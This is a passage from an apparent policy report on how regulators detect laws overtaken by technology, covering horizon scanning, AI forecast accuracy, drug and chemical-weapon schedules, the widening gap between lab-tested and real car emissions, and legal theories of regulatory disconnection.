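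The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, recommended this general approach in October 2021. In its Recommendation for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation, it asked governments to give a body the mandate and money for horizon scanning, to review rules more continuously and to allow supervised experiments. Britain already had its Council by then. OECD recommendations have no legal force, so in 2026 each government still decides how far to follow this one.

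### How often the scanners are right

To test a scanning office properly, an evaluator would count its hits, misses and false alarms by checking which warnings in its old scans came true and which later harms it had flagged. Even then, a warning would look like a false alarm if a government acted on it and prevented the harm.

EFSA's yearly figures count what the experts decided but don't measure whether they were right. In 2018 Donohoe and colleagues found that EFSA had no method for estimating how much risk its work had avoided. They also warned that the judgements rested on limited data and that another group might not reproduce them. EFSA's network has started to build the record an evaluator would need by returning to old issues. In June 2026 it added new evidence to eight earlier briefing notes, according to minutes published by EFSA (2026).

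Conservation scientists have tried to count how many of their early warnings proved right. In 2019 William Sutherland and colleagues reviewed 15 topics that a 2009 scan had identified as likely to matter. They judged that about a third had become important, including microplastic pollution, and that a few had not emerged at all. That is a respectable result, but several of the reviewers had taken part in the original scan, and reviewing only the topics it listed could not show which ones it had missed.

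Forecasts of AI are easier to score because they include numbers and dates. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

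| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
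| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

These misses all follow from the same faster trend in AI, so they are closer to one large mistake than to five. Todd says he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, because progress had sped up in 2024 and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He also misread the test scores, because a rise from 2 to 4 per cent looks trivial. When progress is exponential, it is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

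Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were fairly accurate about its broad economic effects, which matter just as much to lawmakers. They expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. An office that relied on the typical expert would have been right to expect little economic disruption, but it would have planned for much weaker AI than arrived.

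AI may make forecasting cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. An agency could now get good forecasts on hundreds of questions without assembling a panel for each.

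### Seeing the technology, seeing the law, and acting

An office that looks ahead can fail to foresee a technology, or foresee it but not which law it will undermine. It can also foresee both without anyone acting on what it found.

The AI forecasts are a clear case of failing to foresee the technology, or at least how soon it would arrive. Wider searches help with this. In 2018 Donohoe and colleagues criticised EFSA for relying on its expert networks and not running open searches, which can pick up a broader range of issues. EFSA now scans more broadly, which partly answers that criticism. Better forecasts would also help, as would planning for both the typical estimate and the faster pace that more bullish forecasters expect.

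Working out which law will fail is a different skill, because it means judging whether a rule would still protect people if a particular technology spread. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. People who scan for new technologies also have to know the law well enough to question whether it will work. EFSA's filter makes this harder, since staff can drop a signal on the grounds that existing rules cover it. They dropped new "green" chemicals for food packaging and preservatives because such compounds would go through the usual safety assessment. That is probably right, but by the same reasoning they would have dropped AI-designed proteins if nobody had checked whether the usual assessment worked on them. The British government has also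 started with existing laws and checked them against AI.

More scanning doesn't help when officials already know that technology has made a law ineffective and still don't act, as with the email rule. British law already requires departments to review many regulations after they take effect, yet 40 such reviews were overdue in November 2026, down from 47 in May. The Regulatory Policy Committee tracks the backlog, and its chair points out in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) that the departments' most senior officials had promised to fix this.

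Sometimes no office is responsible for a gap in the law. In 2025 EFSA staff noted that insect farming was growing and that animal welfare law did not cover insects. Bottex lists this signal among those "not further considered", explaining that the welfare of insects is outside the legislation.

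## Lists and tests overtaken by new products, 1986–2020

EFSA's experts try to judge products that may not exist yet. Governments can also monitor the products people already sell, use and drive to check whether the law still works on them. Such checks matter most for laws that rely on a proxy, because a new product can satisfy the proxy and still cause the harm the law was meant to prevent. Drug laws and the treaty against chemical weapons use lists of named chemicals, the European Union's limits on car emissions use a laboratory test, and some AI laws use an amount of computation. Lists and tests have been used long enough for there to be a record of how they failed and how people noticed.

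### Drugs that no schedule names

Most governments control drugs by naming them in a schedule, a list attached to a statute. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts the listed drugs into three classes with different penalties. The Act makes it a crime to supply a listed drug without authority, but not to supply an unlisted one, even if it affects people in the same way. Similarly, before 2013, people in New Zealand could generally sell, supply and use any substance that the country's drug law did not classify and its medicines law did not regulate (New Zealand Ministry of Health, 2019).

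A precise list lets people know in advance what is illegal, but it also lets sellers see what is still legal. When a government listed one drug, sellers switched to a slightly different compound that was not on the list, and British shops sold these products openly as "legal highs". Officials call them new psychoactive substances, although chemists first made some of them long ago. The schedules had relied on an unstated assumption that officials could list new drugs faster than they appeared. In 2011 Britain set up a forensic early-warning system to identify these substances. In a report on that system, the Home Office (2018), Britain's interior ministry, counted more than 500 that the 1971 Act already controlled.

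The European Union has run a similar system since 1997. The process usually starts when a forensic or toxicology laboratory identifies an unfamiliar compound in a police or customs seizure, or in a sample from a poisoned patient. National offices in the Reitox network report the find to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), and police forces report through Europol. If the substance is new to Europe, the agency formally notifies every member country so that other laboratories know what to look for.

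In 2025 EUDA notified 50 new substances this way. That brought the number it monitors to 1,050, according to Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week*. National governments have since banned many of the 1,050, so the total is not a count of legal drugs.

Few of these substances go through a formal risk assessment. Under EU rules adopted in 2017, the agency writes an initial report if it, the European Commission or a majority of member states believes a substance may pose health or social risks across the Union. If the report indicates severe public health risks, the Commission can request a risk assessment, which the agency has six weeks to complete. The Commission then decides whether to control the substance across the EU.

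This system detects new drugs much sooner than the old method of waiting for deaths, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which compound will come next. But it can only register a drug that reaches a laboratory able to identify it. EUDA has therefore added sources that do not depend on police seizures, including wastewater analysis, hospital emergencies and the residue in used syringes.

### Faster lists, broader lists and a ban by effect

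Once officials know about a new drug, they can try to list it faster. The 2017 reform gave EU governments six months, instead of a year, to ban a drug after the EU decides to control it. British ministers can issue a temporary order banning the import, production and supply of a drug for 12 months. During that time the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a committee of experts, gathers evidence on whether to ban it permanently.

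Even a list that is updated faster lags behind new products. A generic definition is meant to avoid this delay by banning a whole family of related compounds, including ones that nobody has made yet. The US Congress went further in 1986, when it told courts to treat a drug sold for human consumption as illegal if its structure and effects were "substantially similar" to those of a drug on the two strictest schedules. This rule covers far more drugs than any list, but a seller may not know in advance whether a drug is similar enough to be illegal.

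In December 2016, Britain used a generic definition to control a further group of synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis. Officials called this group the "third generation" because British law already controlled earlier ones, so broad definitions had not stopped the supply of new variants. The new definition was also so broad that its drafters had to exempt several compounds with medical uses.

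The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which came into force that May, dropped the list. It bans the production, supply and import of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would cover coffee and beer, so the Act lists exemptions for food, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. New Zealand had made a similar change in 2013, when it outlawed every psychoactive substance that the government had not approved.

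Parliament required ministers to review the British Act after 30 months. The result, the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), compared conditions before and after the ban against the government's four aims:

| Aim | What the review found |
|---|---|
| End open sales | Largely achieved. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs, and 31 specialist shops closed |
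| End the "cat and mouse" game of new drugs replacing banned ones | Not achieved. New substances kept appearing |
| Reduce use | Use fell considerably among adults, mostly those aged 16 to 24. It did not fall among under-16s, and in prisons it stayed high or rose |
| Reduce harm | Mixed. Deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland |

The review concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the drug-policy group Transform read the same findings as an admission of "extensive failure", because street dealers had taken over the trade and new drugs kept coming. The two mostly disagree about which aims matter. The Act closed a gap in the law, since shops could no longer sell a dangerous drug legally just because nobody had listed it. It did much less to stop people from making new drugs or to protect prisoners and homeless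 people.

The Act's effect on harm is also uncertain. Doctors' enquiries to the National Poisons Information Service about these drugs were already falling before the Act, much as steamboat deaths were before 1852. The ban covered the whole country at once, so the Home Office could not compare results with an area that had no ban. The Home Office was also reviewing its own law, though its finding that new drugs kept appearing is unlikely to be self-serving.

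The review suggests two reasons why chemists kept inventing drugs that were illegal from the start. The 1971 Act carries heavier penalties than the 2016 Act, so chemists still have a reason to avoid the drugs it lists. Their new drugs also sell worldwide, and a compound that is illegal in Britain may be legal elsewhere.

The 2016 Act also did not remove the need to identify each drug. For a prosecution, a forensic laboratory has to match the seized substance to a reference sample, and someone has to show that the substance is psychoactive. If nobody has tested the compound before, police must decide whether to commission tests and bring a case. The Act thus moved some of the work from writing schedules to proving cases in court. Defendants challenged that proof and argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine. By 2018 the Court of Appeal had rejected the medicine argument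 for canisters sold for recreation and held that the gas is psychoactive.

The 2016 Act made an earlier fix, the temporary order, less useful. In December 2016 the Advisory Council recommended temporary orders for a synthetic opioid, U-47,700, and for etizolam and other sedatives. The minister refused because the orders would have moved these drugs from the 2016 Act, which made it a crime to possess them in prison, to the 1971 Act, which has no possession offence for drugs under temporary orders. The government instead put U-47,700 and 16 sedatives on the permanent lists in June 2017. Ministers issued no new temporary orders between the start of the 2016 Act and the review, but the review found no sign that permanent listing had slowed.

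### A ban that turns on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has schedules too, but its ban applies whether or not a chemical is listed in them, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless someone makes, holds or uses it for a purpose the treaty permits, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

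Quantity is important because inspectors cannot see what a factory's managers intend to do with a toxic chemical. The factory may have a good reason to hold some, but inspectors can ask why it holds many times the amount its declared work requires.

The Novichok nerve agents tested the treaty's design. Soviet scientists had developed them during the Cold War, but the schedules did not include them. On 4 March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. The weapon was already illegal under the Convention even though the agent was not listed, whereas a drug law of the older kind might have left it legal.

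Treaty members still made a considerable effort to list the agents, because the schedules determine which chemicals governments must report and open to inspection. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out the duties for chemicals on the strictest list, Schedule 1. A government may work with them only at a few permitted kinds of facility. It must declare a new facility at least 180 days before work begins, admit inspectors, report each year on past and planned activity, and notify the OPCW of transfers to other countries. Before the Novichoks were on the list, a laboratory could make a small amount without triggering any of these duties, so a breach of the ban would have been harder to detect.

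Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed the addition. Russia objected at first, and changed its position after other members accepted its own proposal to add different chemicals, as Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reported for the Arms Control Association. The main steps were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Salisbury attack |
| 14 December 2018 | OPCW staff finish evaluating the three countries' proposal |
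| 27 November 2019 | Treaty members adopt both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The OPCW's director-general notifies all members |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

The members had never changed the schedules before, according to Chemistry World. The treaty makes such a change easier than an ordinary amendment. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) notes that no country had to ratify the change, and it took effect automatically 180 days after the notice. The process still took 27 months from the attack, including almost a year between the staff's evaluation and the vote.

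The updated schedules proved incomplete within weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent, and the OPCW found that it closely resembled the newly listed families but was not on the list. The general purpose criterion covered that agent as well. But both poisonings show that even a ban covering every possible chemical weapon doesn't stop people who are willing to break it and expect to get away with it.

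The drug and weapons cases support using a broad ban together with a list. Under the broad ban, a chemical does not become legal just because it is unlisted, and inspectors and businesses can use the list to know what to look for. AI protein design has raised the same problem of unlisted dangers for companies that screen DNA orders against lists of known dangerous sequences.

### Cars that passed the test

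A test can lose its value even when a law's list is complete. In 2009 the EU set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. These limits protect people from climate change, so what matters is how much cars emit on the road. But the law relied on a laboratory test in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds. A fixed test makes results comparable, but regulators had last amended this one in the 1990s.

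Official figures showed average emissions falling by about 1 per cent a year before the limits were introduced and by about 3 per cent a year afterwards. Carmakers met their 2015 target two years early. The limits would have looked like one of the EU's most successful environmental laws to an official who checked only compliance.

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, analysed fuel records that the owners of 28,000 cars had logged on a German website, Spritmonitor.de. Burning a litre of petrol or diesel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so a car's emissions can be calculated from its fuel use. The group found a growing gap between the drivers' records and the official figures, and then repeated the comparison almost every year with more cars.

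Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined records on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. The sources included websites where drivers log fuel, company fuel cards and road tests by car magazines. The calculation went roughly as follows:

1. Divide all the fuel a car has used by the distance it has travelled. For the German website, the researchers left out cars with less than 1,500 km on record and removed implausible values.
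2. Find the official figure for the same model and version.
3. Subtract the official figure from the real one and divide by the official figure. The result is the gap, so a gap of 20 per cent means that a car emits 20 per cent more on the road than in the test.
4. Average the gaps separately for private and company cars, then give each group equal weight, since each makes up about half of new sales.

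Some drivers are unusually fast or careful, but such differences tend to cancel out over thousands of cars. A harder problem is that people who log their fuel may not be typical. Tietge and colleagues assumed that this bias stays about the same from year to year, so it would affect the size of the gap but not its growth. They also compared the website's results with the German Mobility Panel, a sample chosen to represent the population, and the two agreed well.

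The gap grew from 8 per cent for cars from 2001 to 39 per cent for cars from 2017. The yearly editions differ slightly. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) gave the previous edition's latest figure as about 42 per cent, while the next edition put the gap for 2016 at 40 per cent. Such differences are small compared with the overall rise, which appeared in all 15 sources.

The difference between real and official emissions grew in grams as well as in percentage terms, so the percentage did not rise only because the official figure shrank. Using the website's data, Tietge and colleagues estimated real emissions of 182 grams per kilometre in 2001, against an official 170, and 163 grams in 2017, against an official 119. The difference rose from 12 grams to 44.

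Carmakers had learned to do well in the test. They had to tell the laboratory how much air and rolling resistance to simulate, and independent testers measured higher resistance than they had declared. Studies that Tietge and colleagues reviewed attributed more than a third of the gap between laboratory and road results to these declared values, and one attributed more than half to other tolerances in the test procedure. New technology contributed a smaller share. Systems that switch off the engine when the car stops saved more fuel in the test than on the road, and air conditioning stayed off in the laboratory. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which is consistent with engineers designing new cars with the test in mind.

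Much of this was legal, and a carmaker that declared realistic values had to spend more than its competitors to meet the same limit. Drivers paid around €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied, and 11 governments that based car taxes on those figures lost about €10 billion in 2016.

### A new test and a meter in every car

The EU began replacing the old test in September 2017 with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, which is closer to normal driving. Since 2021 it has also required new cars that run on fuel to have a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. The European Commission says national authorities must now test cars already on the road to check the official values.

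Garages have read the meters during repairs since 2021, and inspectors during periodic inspections since 2023, if the owner agrees. Manufacturers and governments send the readings to the European Environment Agency, which links them to each car's laboratory result. The Euro 7 emissions standard, which applies to new car models from 29 November 2026, requires cars to send their readings to the manufacturer wirelessly.

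*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used these readings for about 8 million cars. The table combines its results with those of the older studies. Hybrids that cannot be plugged in count as combustion cars.

| Cars first registered in | Test | Source of road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 15 combined sources | 8% |
| 2017 | Old | 15 combined sources | 39% |
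| 2021, combustion | New | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023, combustion | New | On-board meters | 19% |
| 2021, plug-in hybrid | New | On-board meters | 265% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrid | New | On-board meters | 401% |

The new test was a real improvement for combustion cars, though estimates of the remaining gap between test results and real driving vary. Drivers' own records showed a gap of only 11 to 12 per cent for 2021–23. The Commission's first report on the meters, which covered 2021 cars, put it at 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Both drivers' records and the meters show the gap slowly growing.

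The test failed much more badly for plug-in hybrids, which are also a clearer case of a new technology making an old test method unreliable. These cars run on a battery that owners charge from the mains, with a combustion engine for when it runs out. Their emissions depend on how often owners charge them, which a laboratory can't measure, so the test assumes that a certain share of driving is electric. The actual share was far lower. On the road, the plug-in hybrids of 2023 emitted about five times their official figure. The readings cover a smaller share of recent cars than of older ones, but a difference that large is hard to explain by sampling.

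The EU has better data but has not yet fully fixed the problem. It lowered the assumed electric share in 2025 and scheduled another adjustment for 2027, but newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reported in June that a draft would suspend future corrections. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to develop a mechanism to tighten a carmaker's targets if its gap grows. Independent researchers had first reported the growing gap 14 years earlier.

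Official figures still overstate progress. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars fell by 28 per cent, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Almost all of the real improvement came from battery-electric cars. Excluding them, real emissions fell by 1 per cent.

### Comparing compliance with outcome

The ICCT found the problem without knowing its cause in advance. Its method is useful for laws on very different subjects because it needs only two series of numbers, one for how well products did under the law's own measure and one for the harm the law was meant to reduce. A growing gap between the two series can reveal a failure that nobody has thought of, whereas a forecaster has to think of the right technology and a laboratory has to identify the right molecule.

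A constant gap between test and road emissions is less worrying than a growing one. If every car emitted 30 per cent more on the road than in the test, a 10 per cent fall in the test would still mean a 10 per cent fall on the road. In the German website's data, the gap grew from 7 per cent in 2001 to 37 per cent in 2017. Official emissions fell by 30 per cent over those years, but real emissions fell by only about 10 per cent (0.70 × 1.37 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.90), so the growing gap cancelled two thirds of the official improvement.

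The comparison requires data that many laws don't produce. Someone has to measure the harm separately from the test, preferably someone other than the regulated companies. Both measurements must cover the same products, which is why the European Environment Agency links each meter reading to that car's laboratory result. The measurements must also start early enough to show what was normal. Drivers had logged their fuel use on the German website since 2001, eight years before the EU set its limits, so the ICCT could reconstruct the history when it first looked in 2012. If the EU had relied on its own meters, the record would have begun in 2021, after the old test was gone.

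Outsiders also need access to the figures. Without public counts of searches of stored email, nobody outside government could have made such a comparison for the 180-day rule. A lack of published figures also weakened the review of the British drug ban. The Home Office had to ask each police force how many arrests it had made and shops it had closed under the Act. It got arrest totals for two dates, three and six months after the Act began, and shop closures for only one of them.

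Even with good data, people can't tell from a growing gap alone what is causing it. The ICCT had to rule out changes in driving style and the spread of biofuels, and it took separate engineering studies to trace most of the gap to the test. A gap can also stop growing for reasons that have little to do with the law. The car gap levelled off after 2015, probably in part because buyers were turning away from diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps.

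The method works best for harms that happen often and in small amounts. Millions of cars burn fuel every day, so a trend shows up within a few years. Nerve agent attacks are too rare to have a rate to track, and waiting for a trend would mean waiting for more attacks. For dangers this rare, inspectors have to look for preparations, such as an undeclared laboratory or more chemicals than the stated use requires.

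## Legal theories of how technology undoes rules, 2004–2012

Officials can tell from a growing gap between compliance and outcome that a rule is failing, but not why. Between 2004 and 2012, several scholars proposed general explanations, and they disagreed about why rules fail. The explanation an official accepts determines whether they reread the statute for problems in its wording or look for the political interests that gain from leaving it alone.

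### Words that no longer fit

Lawyers made much the same complaints about railways, computers and fertility treatment, but specialists in one field seldom looked at another. The Australian scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, compared these fields and found four kinds of problem:

- A new activity may need a rule of its own. Railways, for instance, brought new physical dangers to their workers and to the places they ran through.
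- People may not know how an existing rule applies. Before in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two women, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" became ambiguous.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. The Americans with Disabilities Act stops employers from discriminating against disabled people. As the Supreme Court read it, the Act seemed not to protect a healthy worker whose genes suggested a future illness. Congress passed a separate law against genetic discrimination in 2008.
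- The reason for a rule may disappear. A California law of 1872 treated a husband who lived with his wife as the father of her children unless he was impotent, because people had few other ways to rule him out. Blood tests removed that reason, and the state began to accept them as proof in 1980.

An obsolete rule is often harmless, but it leaves a regulatory gap when the harm it addresses moves to an activity the rule doesn't cover. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which people then did on tape. When copying moved to the internet, the Act stayed in force but no longer compensated owners for most of it.

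A careful drafter can prevent some of this trouble, for example by stating whether "no vehicles in the park" covers bicycles. But no lawmaker in 1800 would have thought to define "mother", because nobody imagined that one woman could carry another's genetic child. Bennett Moses therefore doubts that drafting alone can protect statutes from new technology, even if lawmakers write technology-neutral law, which specifies a purpose, harm or duty rather than a particular technology.

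She illustrates the difficulty with car brakes. Requiring anti-lock brakes favours one product over others that work as well. Setting a maximum stopping distance instead treats existing brakes more equally, but it would exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Lawmakers could avoid that problem by requiring everyone to act to preserve human life, a rule that would never go out of date but would give brake designers no guidance.

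Bennett Moses advised legislatures to state the most general goal that still works in practice and to leave the details to an expert agency, which can revise them faster. In the United States, she also counted on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so American agencies now have less power to settle what ambiguous statutes mean than they had when she wrote.

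She also set out a procedure for finding problems before they reach a court. In shortened form:

1. List the things, activities and relationships that a technology makes possible, and any that it replaces.
2. Ask whether the law should ban or restrict any of the new ones.
3. List the existing rules and, where possible, the purpose of each.
4. Ask whether a rule served its purpose only because the old things existed or the new ones did not.
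5. Ask whether each rule applies to each new thing, and note any doubt.
6. Where a rule does not apply, ask whether its purpose suggests that it should.
7. Where a rule does apply, ask whether that suits its purpose.

Step 4 is to look for unstated assumptions, and the last two steps are to look for under-inclusion and over-inclusion. Bennett Moses concedes that following the procedure rigorously might take a whole career, though an experienced lawyer can skip most of the statute book. The procedure also helps expose lawmakers who use a new technology as an excuse to change a rule they never liked. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez later used her categories to count the gaps that AI had created in American law.

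### Doubt about a rule's purpose

The last steps of that procedure depend on people knowing what a rule is for. Roger Brownsword, the British scholar who wrote of "disconnection", paid more attention to cases in which people no longer agree on a rule's purpose.

In *Regulatory connection I* (2012), Brownsword and Goodwin describe the first task as getting connected, which means bringing a new technology under suitable rules. They warn against calling the absence of special rules a void, because general law on dangerous products and patients' consent still gives people some protection, and it may be clear whether someone should wait for permission when the law is silent. In *Four key regulatory challenges* (2012), they argue that regulators may have to answer for failing to connect a technology to suitable rules, or to reconnect it when the rules no longer fit, just as they may for taking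 too few precautions.

*Regulatory connection II* (2012) covers the later task of keeping law connected to technology. It opens with a parliamentary committee's proposal that Britain's Food Standards Agency review the law on new food technologies every three years. Brownsword and Goodwin ask whether anything works better than regular review. Lawmakers can write technology-neutral rules, let ministers update the details, or encourage judges to read statutes by their purpose. All of these make law more flexible, but they also make it harder for the people who have to obey it to know what it requires.

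In his 2008 book *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution*, Brownsword distinguished two kinds of disconnection. In descriptive disconnection, a rule's words no longer match the technology. In normative disconnection, the technology makes people doubt the purpose or values behind the rule, even if the words still fit.

British embryo law provides examples of both. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and Parliament regulated the field in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to make embryos by cloning, which involves no fertilisation. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Act covered cloned embryos too. The court could repair the mismatch because the Act's purpose was clear. The judges reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human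 embryos created outside the body and had not known that they could be made without fertilisation.

In a harder case in 2005, parents wanted to choose an embryo whose tissue matched that of their sick child, so that the baby could become a donor. The Act allowed the regulator to license tests of whether an embryo was "suitable", and the House of Lords read that word broadly enough to include tissue matching. But interpreting the word could not settle whether parents should choose a child for this reason.

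Brownsword argues that courts can deal with descriptive disconnection through purposive interpretation, but that normative disconnection should normally go back to the legislature. Judges cannot apply a purpose that people are still arguing about. Parliament did take up tissue matching, writing explicit conditions for it into the Act in 2008. An official who follows Brownsword would therefore need to look for definitions that no longer match the technology and for public disputes about what a rule should achieve.

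Brownsword later widened the theory in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), which describes two waves of disruption. In the first, which began with industrialisation, people find that their rules are inadequate. Nineteenth-century courts, for example, began to convict sellers of adulterated food without proof that they had meant harm. In the second, people ask whether they need a rule at all when a machine could prevent the conduct. After someone flew a drone near London's Gatwick airport in December 2018 and flights stopped for two days, the government widened the no-fly zone around airports, while others wanted equipment that would make such a flight impossible.

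### Protection that no law provided

The American lawyer Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, points out that many intrusions never needed a law against them because they took too much work. He calls such barriers latent structural constraints, meaning costs that arise from the current state of technology and happen to prevent unwanted conduct. David Friedman (2001) had made a related point in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, which put changes in the cost of breaking and enforcing rules first among the ways technology affects law.

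Surden uses paper court files as an example. A lawsuit can produce thousands of pages, some with a person's social security number or bank details. Anyone could see them, but they had to visit the records office, request the files from a clerk and read until they found something useful. Hardly anyone did this to strangers. Once courts put searchable records on public websites, the same search took seconds. The difficulty of searching paper files had protected people's privacy as a law might have, and putting the records online removed that protection without any vote to do so.

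Protection that depends on high cost tends to disappear suddenly. Some people will break a law despite the penalty, but a high enough cost stops nearly everyone, so when the cost falls, nearly everyone can act at once. Officials may also have no record that the protection existed. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), which concerned a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

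Surden suggests that officials ask what effort or expense a new technology reduces, what unwanted conduct that burden now prevents, and what else could prevent it without restricting good uses. He applies these questions to radio tags, small chips that let a shop's computer identify goods at a distance. If most goods carried readable tags, a stranger could learn what was in a closed briefcase without opening it. Before tags spread that far, lawmakers could forbid such scanning or require encryption.

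Surden warns against simply restoring the old barrier, because it also blocked harmless and useful activities. Somebody still has to decide which of the newly feasible activities are harmful. Surden's questions don't settle that, but officials can use them to work out where to look, and prices are fairly easy to watch. In 2007 he noted that the expense of sequencing DNA kept people from secretly testing a stranger for disease risks. By about 2010, the cost of sequencing had fallen 100,000-fold in a decade.

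### Rules that change too slowly

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that the underlying trouble is that technology develops ever faster while legislatures, agencies and courts work no faster than before, and in some cases more slowly. He called this the "pacing problem". The idea resembles Ogburn's cultural lag, but Marchant added that the lag is growing.

Marchant saw two causes. One is that lawmakers write rules as though nothing will change. In 1990, the US Congress set requirements for states with too much ozone in their air, graded by how far each state exceeded the existing limit. But the law also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency revised it in 1997, the grades no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

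The other cause is that institutions have slowed down. American agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend a regulation in court, which discourages them from updating old ones, although scholars dispute how far this has gone. Legislators often return to a subject only after a crisis. Marchant's example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists later concluded that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts rejected the exemptions, and Congress did not act until 1996.

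Even then Congress exempted only pesticide residues. It had adopted a matching clause on colourings in 1960, and the FDA cited that clause in January 2025 when it banned a red food dye that causes cancer in male rats. The mechanism does not occur in humans, so the dye fell outside the clause's purpose.

Marchant gave strong evidence that science has accelerated. One public database grew from 606 DNA sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. But such figures don't show how many rules failed because of new discoveries. To show that law is falling further behind, he relied mainly on individual cases and on statements by experts in fields such as nanotechnology and genetics, who have more reason to notice a rule that fails than one that works. The studies that measured delays in copyright law and in drug withdrawals do not show that those delays are growing.

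Bennett Moses objects that the picture of a race treats law and technology as things whose progress anyone could measure, though she accepts that it contains some truth, because new technology does cause legal problems. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she observed that most new technology does not require the law to change. For example, killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder. Other lawyers go further and argue that existing law usually adapts by itself.

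The difference in speed between technology and lawmaking explains some failures well, especially those of rules that name particular products, as drug schedules do. Officials can compare how long it takes to revise such a rule with how soon the next product will appear. Marchant suggested expiry dates, scheduled reviews and independent bodies that could adjust rules quickly. He also accepted that lawmakers should sometimes wait. American courts, for example, had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before scientists had adequate data.

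### Gaps that someone wants to keep

None of this explains why a legislature would leave a gap open for decades after learning of it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, offered an explanation from American social policy. He argued that welfare programmes had come to protect families against a smaller share of their risks, because families faced different risks under largely unchanged rules. He called this "drift". Hacker was disagreeing with other researchers, who had concluded that the programmes survived the 1980s and 1990s largely intact since politicians had changed few of the rules.

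One of his cases began in 1974, when Congress passed a law on workplace benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. At the time, insurers ran most plans and pooled the risks of many firms. Companies then rushed to set up their own plans, which freed them from state rules and from sharing other firms' risks. When states later tried to extend health coverage, the clause hindered them. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the law, and they succeeded.

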